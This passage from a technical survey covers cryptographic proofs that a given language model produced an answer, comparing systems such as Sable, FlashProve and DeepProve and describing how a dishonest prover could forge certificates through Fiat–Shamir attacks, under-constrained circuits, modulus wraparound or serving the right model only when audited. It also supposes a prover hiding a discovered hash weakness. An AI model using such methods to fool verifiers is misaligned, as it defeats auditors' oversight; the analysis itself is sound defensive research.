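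Non-interactive certificates can be statistically sound if the verifier does enough of the work. Ngo and Kim construct some for learning algorithms that use no random numbers of their own. The verifier needs far less data than the learner did, but it still has to simulate the algorithm, so it saves no computing time. For algorithms that use random numbers, their construction relies on Fiat–Shamir, so the guarantee is only computational.

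A live conversation is also less vulnerable than a certificate to later attacks. If someone breaks a hash function in 2030, a conversation from 2026 is still good evidence, because the prover would have needed the attack at the time. A certificate from 2026 is good evidence only if someone can show that it existed before the break, since a forger could produce one later and backdate it.

### More hardware or a better idea

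More hardware alone is little help in breaking a well-chosen hash function. Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. If a billion GPUs each computed a trillion hashes per second, far more than real ones can, the search would take about 11 billion years.

A much stronger prover might find a shortcut for forging proofs. With pairing-based commitments, a prover who learned to recover s from its encoding [s] could compute the setup's secret τ and then forge any number of proofs. With hash-based certificates, the shortcut might be in the hash function, in the way Fiat–Shamir uses it, or in the coding theory that determines how many positions the verifier samples.

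### Proving false statements under Fiat–Shamir

The usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, a source of perfectly random answers that anyone can query but that has no short description. A real hash function, however, is a short program. Theorists have long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed most of those protocols to fail.

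*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a common type of proof, in which the prover commits to a witness, proves a circuit's output with GKR, and uses Fiat–Shamir to remove the interaction with the verifier. For any hash function, the attacker can write a circuit and produce an accepted proof of a false statement about it. Given any circuit and any desired output, the attacker can also write a second circuit that computes the same function, together with an accepted proof that it gives the desired output. An auditor who tested the second circuit on many inputs would find nothing wrong.

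Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain the trick with a toy protocol in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. The prover claims that a circuit C, run on an input x and a private witness w, outputs y. It commits to w, receives a random challenge ρ, and then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C outputs either y or a 0 followed by ρ. The second condition seems harmless because nobody can predict ρ. Under Fiat–Shamir, though, ρ is a hash of the messages so far, so a cheating prover can write a circuit that computes the commitment and the hash, then outputs a 0 followed by that hash. The verifier will accept the claim that this circuit outputs a string starting with 1, even though it never does.

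GKR has no such loophole in its rules, but its first challenge is the point r₀ at which the verifier evaluates the extension of the claimed output. A circuit that can compute the hash can also compute r₀. It can then output a list that differs from the claimed one but whose extension has the same value at r₀, and the prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. Arnon and Yogev write that this family of attacks casts serious doubt on deployed systems, some of which secure blockchain networks. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical break from it, because the situations it needs are still highly contrived. For neural networks, how much the attack matters depends on who writes the circuit. If the verifier fixes the circuit for a known architecture, the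 prover has no place to insert the hash. A virtual machine that proves any program the prover submits gives the prover much more freedom. Recursion has to put the hash inside a circuit, because a circuit that checks a Fiat–Shamir proof must recompute the challenges, but the verifier can still fix that circuit in advance. The known attack doesn't carry over directly to a fixed circuit, but this doesn't prove that a fixed circuit is safe.

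One possible repair is to allow only circuits too small to compute the hash, or to choose a hash too slow for any permitted circuit. Khovratovich and colleagues suggested this, and Arnon and Yogev consider it highly impractical, since hash functions are designed to be simple and proof systems to handle huge circuits. They propose a puzzle instead:

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle.
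2. It solves the puzzle, which must take more work than the whole circuit being proved.
3. It hashes the statement, the message and the solution together to get the challenge.

A circuit can no longer compute its own challenge, because solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit has. The verifier only checks the solution, which is quick. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would not prevent this, because a lucky guess has a small chance of solving it immediately. Sable's hash puzzle does not prevent it either.

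Arnon and Yogev prove their version of Fiat–Shamir secure in a model where the circuit can also query the random oracle. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir fails in this model. Their proof covers protocols with three messages and leaves protocols with many rounds, such as sum-check, for later work. They also warn that real hash functions have structure that the model leaves out, which an attacker could exploit. Cryptographers have proved Fiat–Shamir secure under standard assumptions for a few specific protocols, but these constructions are rarely efficient enough to use.

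### How many positions the verifier must sample

Hash-based proofs also depend on a question in coding theory. In the scheme from the last section, the prover evaluates a polynomial with n coefficients at 2n points and puts the values in a Merkle tree. These values form a *Reed–Solomon codeword*, and the ratio of coefficients to points, here 1/2, is the *rate* R of the code. A dishonest prover can commit to a list that isn't a codeword, such as one where half the values come from one polynomial and half from another. The prover might then wait for the verifier's point r, open whichever polynomial suits it, and hope the verifier samples only the matching half.

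If a list differs from every codeword in at least a share δ of its positions, s random samples all miss the fault with probability at most (1 − δ)ˢ. The larger the δ that the security analysis can handle, the fewer samples the verifier needs and the shorter the proof. But a large δ also helps the prover, because the list may then lie within distance δ of many codewords, and the prover can choose among them. The folding step could also help the prover, because two lists e and o that are both far from any codeword might combine into a list e + β · o that is close to one if the challenge β is unlucky. A *proximity gap* theorem shows that if the combination is close to a codeword for more than a few values of β, then e and o were themselves close to codewords, on the same positions.

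Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Ishai, Kopparty and Saraf proved theorems of this kind up to the *Johnson radius*, δ = 1 − √R, and conjectured that they hold up to *capacity*, δ = 1 − R. At Sable's rate of 1/2, an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ requires the following numbers of samples at these two limits.

| Share of wrong positions the analysis covers | Chance that one sample misses | Samples needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
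| 25% (only one codeword can be this close) | 75% | 241 | Proven |
| 29% (Johnson radius) | 71% | 200 | Proven |
| Nearly 50% (capacity) | Just over 50% | Just over 100 | Refuted in its original form |

The conjecture therefore cut the number of samples in half, and several deployed systems relied on it.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved the conjecture, along with related ones by the designers of the proof systems DEEP-FRI and WHIR. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, six papers on the subject appeared in quick succession, and many commentators called them a huge blow to SNARKs. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) gave the most direct evidence of practical harm in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*. The success of their attack depends on how many codewords lie near a list, and the attack is strong when the data come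 from a small field and the challenges from a larger field built on top of it. Many fast provers use this setup, and the attack applies to parameter ranges that systems use in practice.

These results left open whether the conjecture fails only in a thin band just below capacity. In *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, Kambiré (2026) worked out a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin to show that the conjecture fails at a distance of order 1/log n below capacity for a code of length n, a distance that shrinks as codes get longer. In autumn 2026, Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng proved that at any fixed distance below capacity, the number of nearby codewords stays polynomial in the field size, provided the field's characteristic (the prime it is built on) exceeds the number of coefficients. Jeronimo (2026) extended their method to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic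 List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) give a simpler proof of both theorems and note that AI helped resolve both problems. Jeronimo describes exchanges with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro as crucial to the main results.

The condition on the characteristic matters. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) shows that over some fields of small characteristic, the number of nearby codewords grows faster than any polynomial just past the Johnson radius. The codes in this result use every element of the field as an evaluation point and have particular rates, such as 1/4. The paper also shows that over prime fields, the number of nearby codewords below capacity is not always bounded by a constant. The new theorems don't apply to a prover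 that computes in binary fields, but Sable's prime is large enough for them to cover polynomials of up to about two billion coefficients.

Even there, designers can't yet use the theorems to set the parameters of a real system. Jeronimo's guarantee for an error of 2⁻ᵏ requires a field with more than 2ᵏ · nᶜ elements, where n is the number of points and C depends on the distance to capacity. With 2²⁴ points and the field of about 2²⁴⁸ elements from which Sable draws the challenges for its commitment, the guarantee covers an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ only if C is below 5. Jeronimo claims no competitive value for C, and Alrabiah and colleagues point out that the corresponding exponent in the theorem of Brakensiek and colleagues grows doubly exponentially as the distance to capacity shrinks. The largest safe δ is also unknown. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi,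 2026) surveys these questions for the Proximity Prize, which the Ethereum Foundation set up to get them answered.

### Proven and conjectured security levels

A security level of 100 bits means that a forger should need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps of work. Two certificates can both claim this level even though one relies on a theorem and the other on a conjecture. The error of 2⁻¹⁰³ that Solberg states for Sable uses proven proximity bounds, so the refutations do not affect it. The billion imaginary GPUs above would need about 300 years to make 2¹⁰³ attempts. The error bound still assumes a random oracle, and it does not cover the program that runs the protocol.

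Other developers have been moving from conjectured to proven security levels. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports targets of 100 bits of provable security by May 2026 and 128 by December for virtual machines that prove Ethereum transactions. It says it is doubtful that every team will meet them within the limits on proof size. In its *better codes challenge* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation invites people to use AI agents to try to raise the proven bound for one Reed–Solomon problem. The proof checker Lean tests every entry.

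### What AI cryptanalysis shows about the assumptions

Nobody has proved that a practical hash function or elliptic curve is secure. The evidence is that capable people have tried to break it and failed, and how strong that evidence is depends on how capable they were compared with the prover.

Such evidence can weaken quickly, as it did for HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026). Nobody had deployed it, and the attack did not break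 lattice cryptography in general. But halving a strength measured in bits reduces the attacker's work to its square root. If a similar attack took a proof system from 128 bits to 64, a single GPU performing a trillion steps per second could forge a certificate in about seven months.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had produced, all with machine-checked proofs. Three support the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices in time that grows only a little faster than a polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures.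 The panel expects the attack to improve, and still advises organizations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

Neither result affects the proof systems in use for language models. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, while zkLLM gets its short proofs from a pairing-based commitment. LaBRADOR, Greyhound and LatticeFold do rely on lattices, and assume that short vectors in structured lattices are hard to find. The panel's finding about ML-KEM and ML-DSA doesn't show whether these proof systems are safe, because they use different problems and parameters. The choice of hash function also affects what a proof assumes. Designers of recursive proofs often use newer functions with a simple algebraic form, which are easier to express as equations. Solberg kept the conventional function BLAKE3, which needs a larger circuit, to avoid a further assumption.

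We know about these attacks because the people who found them published them. A prover that found a weakness in the hash function behind its own certificates would have every reason to hide it, and its forged certificates would pass the same checks as honest ones. A verifier who suspects this should therefore prefer wide security margins, assumptions that strong AI systems have publicly tried to break, and live challenges where possible. The prover could still have found a weakness in secret, and only the statistically sound protocols would remain sound if it had.

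### Equations that allow more than the computation

The proof shows only that the prover's values satisfy the circuit's equations. If the designer wrote equations that wrong values also satisfy, the prover can cheat without breaking any assumption, even when the protocol is statistically sound. Specialists call such a circuit *under-constrained*.

For example, to divide a value v by 16 and round down, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that v = 16q + r. For v = 50, the right answer is q = 3 and r = 2. If the designer forgets to limit r, the prover can choose any q and set r to whatever is left over. Limiting r to the range 0 to 15 isn't enough when the arithmetic is modulo 97, because the prover can then use q = 21 and r = 5. These pass the check because 16 × 21 + 5 = 341, which leaves remainder 50 when divided by 97. The circuit must also limit q to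 rule out such false answers. A language model rounds billions of times per reply, so a single missing limit could give a prover a great deal of control over the output.

Faults of this kind in deployed systems have let attackers forge transactions, and they are hard to notice from outside because the verifier sees only the proof. The programs ezkl and zkml, which translate neural networks into circuits, guard against them by adding checks everywhere, many of which repeat what other equations already guarantee. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that removed 25.5% of the equations on average, and up to 48.7%, and cut proving time by a third on average.

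Developers thus have a strong reason to remove checks, but doing it by hand is risky. Suppose a circuit that computes modulo 97 requires x + y = 10, with x and y each between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed, because it follows from the other and the equation. If a developer removes both, the prover can use x = 50 and y = 57, which sum to 10 modulo 97. Xue and colleagues' tool avoids this by recording which facts support each conclusion and rejecting circular support. It can't search for every possible removal, because deciding exactly whether even one check is unnecessary is computationally intractable in general.

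A tool like this preserves the original circuit's guarantees and its mistakes. Solberg goes further for Sable by proving that each building block of the circuit has exactly one output that satisfies its equations, and that no equation holds only because a value wrapped around. Those theorems cover only the equations, so ordinary testing has to establish that the software implements them. A stronger prover may be better than the verifier at finding cases the tests missed.

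## Proving which model produced an answer

Solberg timed Sable on requests with about 4,080 tokens of input, such as a customer's document, and a 16-token answer. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion public weights. The proof has to show that this model chose all 16 tokens and stopped when its stopping rule required.

A server normally produces the answer one token at a time and keeps intermediate values from earlier tokens in memory. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a circuit copying this procedure would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to model the computer's memory. Current provers avoid both problems by working on the finished text. Each token's score depends only on the tokens before it, so a single forward pass over the prompt and answer together reproduces every score the server used. The prover proves this pass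 and then the 16 token choices.

### An integer version of the network

A proof needs exact arithmetic, and floating-point results vary with the software and the batch. Designers therefore replace the network with an *integer surrogate*, a whole-number version whose outputs differ slightly from the original's.

In Sable's surrogate, the values that pass from layer to layer are 24-bit integers, while the weights and the inputs to matrix products are 8-bit integers. Before a product, the surrogate divides each row of inputs by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127, then rounds. For example, the row (1000, −310, 50) is divided by 8 and becomes (125, −39, 6). Multiplying back by 8 gives (1000, −312, 48), so two of the three entries have changed slightly. The surrogate then multiplies and adds the small integers exactly, which suits sum-check, and rounds only when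 it corrects for the powers of two after the sum.

A single very large entry would force a large divisor on its whole row and round the small entries to zero. Trained networks produce such outliers, so the program that converts the model applies a fixed random rotation to the activations, which spreads each outlier across its row. The program also builds the rotation into the weights, so that in exact arithmetic the rotated network would compute the same function as before.

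Lookup tables replace the remaining functions. In attention, the step where each token draws on the tokens before it, the model gives every earlier token a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into shares. Sable's surrogate subtracts each score from the highest one in its row and looks up the difference in a table of about eight million rounded exponentials. The entries fall from 1,024 for a difference of zero to 0 for large differences. Another table supplies the reciprocal that makes the shares add up to about one.

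For an open model, anyone can run the conversion program on the public weights, which takes less than four minutes on one GPU. The program uses floating point, so runs on different hardware can round a few ties differently. The published commitment determines which version is authoritative.

### From the commitment to the verifier's decision

Sable handles the customer's request in these steps.

1. Before any request arrives, the provider commits to the surrogate's weights. It also publishes a digest of every other constant, including the tables.
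2. The client sends its prompt and a random number, and the server runs the surrogate and returns the answer.
3. The prover repeats the forward pass one layer at a time. It commits to each layer's intermediate values and counts how often the layer used each table entry.
4. The prover hashes these commitments to get the random challenges for the lookups.
5. The prover works backward from the answer to the prompt. In each layer, lookups prove the rounding and the softmax, which leaves claims about the outputs of matrix products at random points. Sum-check turns each of these into a claim about the weights and a claim about the product's input.
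6. A single opening proof covers all the claims about committed data.
7. The verifier compares the commitments with the published ones, recomputes the challenges, checks every round of sum-check, and checks 153 sampled positions of the committed data.

For the 4,096-token request, the prover makes about 108 billion lookups, all into one table of 67 million rows. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

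Softmax needs more than a table lookup, because the prover also has to show that it subtracted each score from the true highest score. For each row, the prover names the token it claims has the highest score, and sum-check proves that token's score. If any other score were higher, its difference would be negative, and the lookup would fail because the table contains no negative differences.

Proving the choice of a token works similarly. When the model always takes the top-scoring token (*greedy* decoding), the prover shows that the chosen token's score is at least as high as that of every other entry in the vocabulary. Qwen2.5-32B has 152,064 entries, so 16 tokens require about 2.4 million comparisons. Ties go to the earlier entry.

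For random sampling, the surrogate gives each token a whole-number share and lines the shares up. If three tokens have shares 5, 3 and 2, they cover the numbers 0 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 9. The surrogate takes a fraction from the seed, multiplies it by the total of 10 and rounds down to get the number that picks the token. A fraction of one half gives 5, which picks the second token. Sable proves the multiplication and both boundaries, which adds almost nothing to the proving time.

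The proof must also be tied to a single request. The prover's hashing starts with the weight commitment, the decoding settings, the client's random number, and hashes of the prompt and the answer. Changing one token of the answer would change every challenge, so the server can't edit the answer or attach an old proof to a new prompt. The client's number also prevents the server from choosing the seed for sampling. However, the server can still refuse to answer when the resulting seed is unfavorable, in case the client tries again with another number. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

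This works only if the customer can see the whole token sequence, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places before the customer's text). Commercial providers often keep their system prompts secret. FlashProve-Next, Song's design for commercial models, has the provider commit to its hidden prompts along with the weights.

### Why no value may wrap around the modulus

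The proof requires that any equation that holds modulo Sable's prime, 2,130,706,433, also hold for ordinary whole numbers. The sums in matrix products are small enough to meet this requirement, but the circuit sometimes multiplies a sum by a power of two, and the result can exceed the prime.

This could go wrong in normalization, a step that rescales a row of activations according to its length. Suppose the sum of the squared entries is 130,050. The surrogate needs the inverse square root of this number, and its table covers inputs from 16,384 to 65,535, so it divides by 4 and looks up 32,512. For sums below the table's range, it multiplies by a power of two instead. If the circuit let a prover multiply here too, the prover could choose 2¹⁴ as the factor. The product is 2,130,739,200, which exceeds the prime by 32,767. That remainder falls inside the table's range, so every equation would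 hold modulo the prime, and the circuit would treat the row as about 255 times shorter than it is. Sable prevents this with one more lookup, which permits multiplication only for sums below 65,536, whose products can't reach the prime.

Gaps like this are easy to leave open. While developing Sable, Solberg ran a randomized search and found such false values in a rounding step that lacked one bound. The final circuit includes the bound, and an automatic test confirms that it rejects the forged values. FlashProve works modulo a 64-bit prime, so values can grow much larger before they wrap, but each number takes twice as much memory.

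### From image classifiers to large language models

In 2021 zkCNN used sum-check to prove convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers. Two later tools, ezkl and ZKML, instead compile a model into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. They support many kinds of network but scale poorly to large ones. Wang (2026) reports in *NanoZK* that ZKML takes about an hour to produce a proof on ordinary processors, and that ezkl ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine for anything beyond very small components of a language model.

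In 2024 zkLLM combined sum-check for the matrix operations with a lookup argument for the other functions and a dedicated protocol for attention. It proved each inference in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved an inference by GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in less than 25 seconds, and measured a 185-fold speedup over ZKML.

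These times may not be for complete inferences. Gailly and colleagues, whose system DeepProve competes with both, describe zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components such as softmax. DeepProve covers every token the model generates. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open model from Google, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over many machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

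Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately. Each proof takes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that one layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Different machines can therefore prove different layers, and the proofs for all 12 layers of a GPT-2-sized model total only about 83 kilobytes. Proving is slow, however. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds on a processor. For GPT-2's width of 768, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for the model. The scheme also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break.

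### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as open source in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*: half of its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so only about 17 billion weights are active for any one token. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq 2026), the prover's work grows with the number of active weights, not the total. The prover loads the weights from main memory one layer at a time, so it can run on a single H100, a data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

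The system works on finished requests in batches. With 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, it handles about 110 tokens per second, so the batch takes about 221 seconds, or about 9 seconds per request. A request run alone takes nearly a minute. The overhead is 72 to 94 times, measured against vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the same model on eight H100s. According to Pogorelec, the higher figure comes from the heaviest load tested.

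By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the greedy choice that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. Proving a 300-token answer this way would take 300 proofs, or about 45 minutes of GPU time if each proof covered a full window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

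In exchange, the proof hides the weights. Committing to them takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to commit again, because each batch of requests opens more positions of the encoded weights and the randomness mixed into the encoding can hide only a limited number of them. Solberg gives the maximum as 688,127 batches. At 221 seconds per batch, one GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a thousand GPUs would take less than two days.

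The team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but the programs that run it have only been tested. FlashProve includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, and Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. The prover has no formal checks, which is a greater risk for the provider than for the customer. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but the prover also applies the masking that keeps the weights secret, and a mistake there could leak them.

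### Comparing the systems

For the 4,096-token request, Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. This costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so Solberg intends it for open models and for auditors who can handle large files.

| System | Model | What a proof covers | Prover cost | Proof size | Verifier time | Weights hidden |
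|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Every generated token | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 size, 12 layers | Every layer, for one input | About 14 GPU-minutes (projected) | About 83 KB | 22 ms for a layer's feed-forward part, longer for attention | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | By default, one greedy token after up to 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request in batches of 24; 72 to 94 times serving | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | Yes |
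| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Every generated token, sampling and stopping; 4,096 tokens in all | 92.5 s; 50 times serving | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one core | No |

The two overhead figures have different baselines. Solberg's factor of 50, which falls to 41 for a 16,384-token text, compares proving with Sable's own engine for serving the integer surrogate. That engine takes 1.86 seconds for the request. SGLang, a faster serving program that uses 8-bit floating point, takes about 1.1 seconds, and against that baseline Sable's factor is about 90. The headline numbers therefore don't show that Sable has half the overhead of FlashProve. Solberg also calculates that Sable and FlashProve take about the same time per active weight and token when Sable proves a dense model, and that FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster when both prove mixtures of experts. FlashProve does this while hiding the weights, though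 only on short texts.

Length is a serious limit for both. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the length, and at 16,384 tokens it accounts for about half of Sable's work. A proof for that length takes 397.5 seconds and costs 28 cents. When Solberg tried 32,768 tokens, the prover ran out of GPU memory. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, so its measured overhead gives little idea of the overhead for a long conversation.

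At FlashProve's measured overhead, proving even one reply in a hundred would add 72 to 94% to a provider's GPU time, so no provider could practically prove every reply. An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a small random sample. This only works if the provider has fixed its replies before the auditor chooses the sample, since otherwise it could serve the right model only when it expects a check. Proving replies in batches takes less computation per reply but can leak data. A Sable batch proof reveals values from every text in the batch to the verifier, so the texts must all belong to one client, or the verifier must be an auditor who is allowed to see them all.

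### What the surrogate costs in fidelity

Sable's proof covers the integer surrogate, not the original floating-point model, so how closely the two agree has to be measured separately. Solberg ran both versions of Qwen2.5-32B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that their top-scoring next tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. The surrogate's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of that gap came from storing the queries and keys, the numbers that attention multiplies to get its scores, in only 8 bits.

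The one-in-seven figure overstates the loss in quality because many positions in ordinary text have several reasonable continuations with nearly equal scores, and a tiny rounding error can swap the top two. The differences are smaller on tests with definite answers. For the two Qwen3 models that Solberg also converted, the surrogate scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys closed 53% of the perplexity gap for one of these models and 23% for the other, without changing the resources needed for the proof.

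Other losses occur only in unusual cases. Sable's surrogate rounds the share of any token less than 1/8,192 as likely as the top choice to zero, so it never samples that token. On some inputs, an intermediate value would fall outside its permitted range, so the surrogate has no defined output and an honest prover has to abort.

FlashProve's surrogate differs from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These rates are lower than Sable's, but they come from a different model, and Anthropic ran no tests like MMLU on it. Wang reports much smaller losses for NanoZK, where perplexity changed by less than 0.0001 after 16-bit tables replaced softmax and similar functions. That measurement covers only the effect of the tables, and NanoZK's large field allows more precise numbers than a fast 31-bit prover can use.

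Small differences cause problems when a provider serves the floating-point model and tries to prove its replies with the surrogate. If the two disagree independently at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would pass a strict greedy check. Disagreements tend to cluster where the model is uncertain, so the share that passes is probably higher, but many honest replies would still fail.

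One solution is to serve the surrogate itself, as Sable requires. The customer then gets exactly the text that the proof covers, but from a slightly weaker model on an engine that takes about 75% longer than the floating-point one. FlashProve's optional setting for stored replies keeps the original model and accepts tokens that the surrogate did not rank first. A looser standard accepts more honest replies but also more replies from other models, depending on how similar the models' predictions are. Song's FlashProve-Next uses no surrogate and checks samples of the floating-point computation itself, within stated error limits.

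## Checking the arithmetic that GPUs really do

Honest runs of the same floating-point computation can differ slightly, so a proof about one has to allow for the difference. Language models usually store activations in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can hold only even numbers. Suppose a GPU adds 256 + 1 + 1 and rounds every partial sum to bf16. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 257 to 256, then adds the second 1 and gets 256 again. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258.

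GPUs split long sums among many units that work at the same time. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* that programmers usually can't control the order of the additions, so the same program can give different results on the same machine. The order and the rounding also depend on the *kernel* (the GPU routine that carries out an operation), the GPU model, the software library versions and the number of GPUs that share a matrix.

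Subtraction makes the discrepancy worse. In bf16, 256 + 1 − 256 is 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is done first. According to *TOPLOC*, most bf16 errors in language models come from false zeros like this one. When such an error changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the rest of the reply changes too.

The differences are still small compared with the effect of changing the model. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) ran the same three-token texts in batches of different sizes and added up the differences in scores over the entire vocabulary, as reported in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. The total never exceeded 10.9, spread over several hundred thousand scores. One more training step produced a total difference of at least 471, and rounding the weights to 8 bits produced one of at least 3,499.

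FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving an integer surrogate. The alternatives below work with the floating-point computation itself.

### Sum-check with an error bound

In exact sum-check, the verifier rejects if two field elements differ at all. Bitan and colleagues give the verifier a tolerance. The prover claims that a sum over v bits equals H, and in round k the verifier accepts if

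|sₖ(0) + sₖ(1) − sₖ₋₁(rₖ₋₁)| ≤ δ/2ᵏ⁻¹,

where H takes the place of sₖ₋₁(rₖ₋₁) in the first round. The tolerance halves each time because half as many terms remain to be summed. If the verifier accepts, H is very likely within some larger distance Δ of the true sum.

The gap between δ and Δ is necessary because, with real numbers, a cheating prover can reduce its error gradually. In a finite field, a false claim stays false unless the prover gets a lucky challenge. Suppose H is too large by 1 and the verifier draws its challenges from the real numbers between 0 and 1. The prover sends the true polynomial plus X. This passes the check exactly, because the extra term is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, which adds up to the error in H. If the challenge is 0.3, the remaining error is 0.3, and the prover can do the same in the next round. After 30 rounds the error is typically less than a trillionth of its original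 size.

The verifier therefore needs to know how often a polynomial is small, not just how often it is zero. Das and colleagues use a bound for challenges drawn from N evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. If f has degree at most D and its largest magnitude on the circle is M, then

Pr[|f(r)| ≤ αM] ≤ D(α^(1/D) + 1/N).

For example, a quadratic falls below a millionth of its maximum at no more than about 0.2% of the circle. Bitan and colleagues use a related bound and follow the error through all the rounds. For a polynomial of degree d in each variable and a set S of challenges on the circle, the verifier accepts a claim that is off by more than Δ with probability at most

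vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c), where c is about 2d.

The first term is the error of exact sum-check. The second comes from approximation and can be large. For the inner product of two lists of about a billion numbers each, v is 30 and d is 2, so the verifier's tolerance must be 2¹¹¹ times finer than Δ just to bring the error down to one half. An error below 2⁻³⁰ requires a tolerance 2²²⁷ times finer than Δ and a larger set of challenges. Even 64-bit floating point has only 53 significant binary digits, so the prover has to redo the sums using several machine words per number. Bitan and colleagues expect this to take less computation than encoding everything in a finite field, since far fewer operations need the high precision, but they have not yet measured a prover's speed.

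Fiat–Shamir hashing weakens the protocol much more than it weakens exact sum-check. A cheating prover can privately retry each round until the error shrinks enough to move on to the next. The chance of success on each try is bounded by about 2(δ/Δ)^(1/(vd)), which is one in seven in the example with a factor of 2²²⁷. A few hashes per round might therefore be enough to cheat, and Bitan and colleagues describe a strategy that comes close to the bound. Reducing the bound to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 6,000 extra bits of precision. They conjecture that running many copies in parallel would also fix the problem, but for now the protocol is best suited to live interaction with a verifier.

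Das and colleagues extend the method from a single sum to a layered circuit. In exact GKR, the verifier combines claims about two points in a layer into one claim about a random point on the line through them, but that point usually lies off the unit circle, where the error bound doesn't apply. Their verifier instead receives both claimed values, a and b, then draws a random λ from the circle and continues with a + λb. The prover can't make the errors in a and b cancel, because it must send both before seeing λ. Das and colleagues then work backward from the input, which the verifier can check itself, to find how large an error must be at each earlier step to remain detectable.

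The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact value. It rejects any output that is off by more than Δ, except with a small chosen probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The result guarantees nothing for outputs in between. The number of extra bits needed to separate Δ₀ from Δ grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

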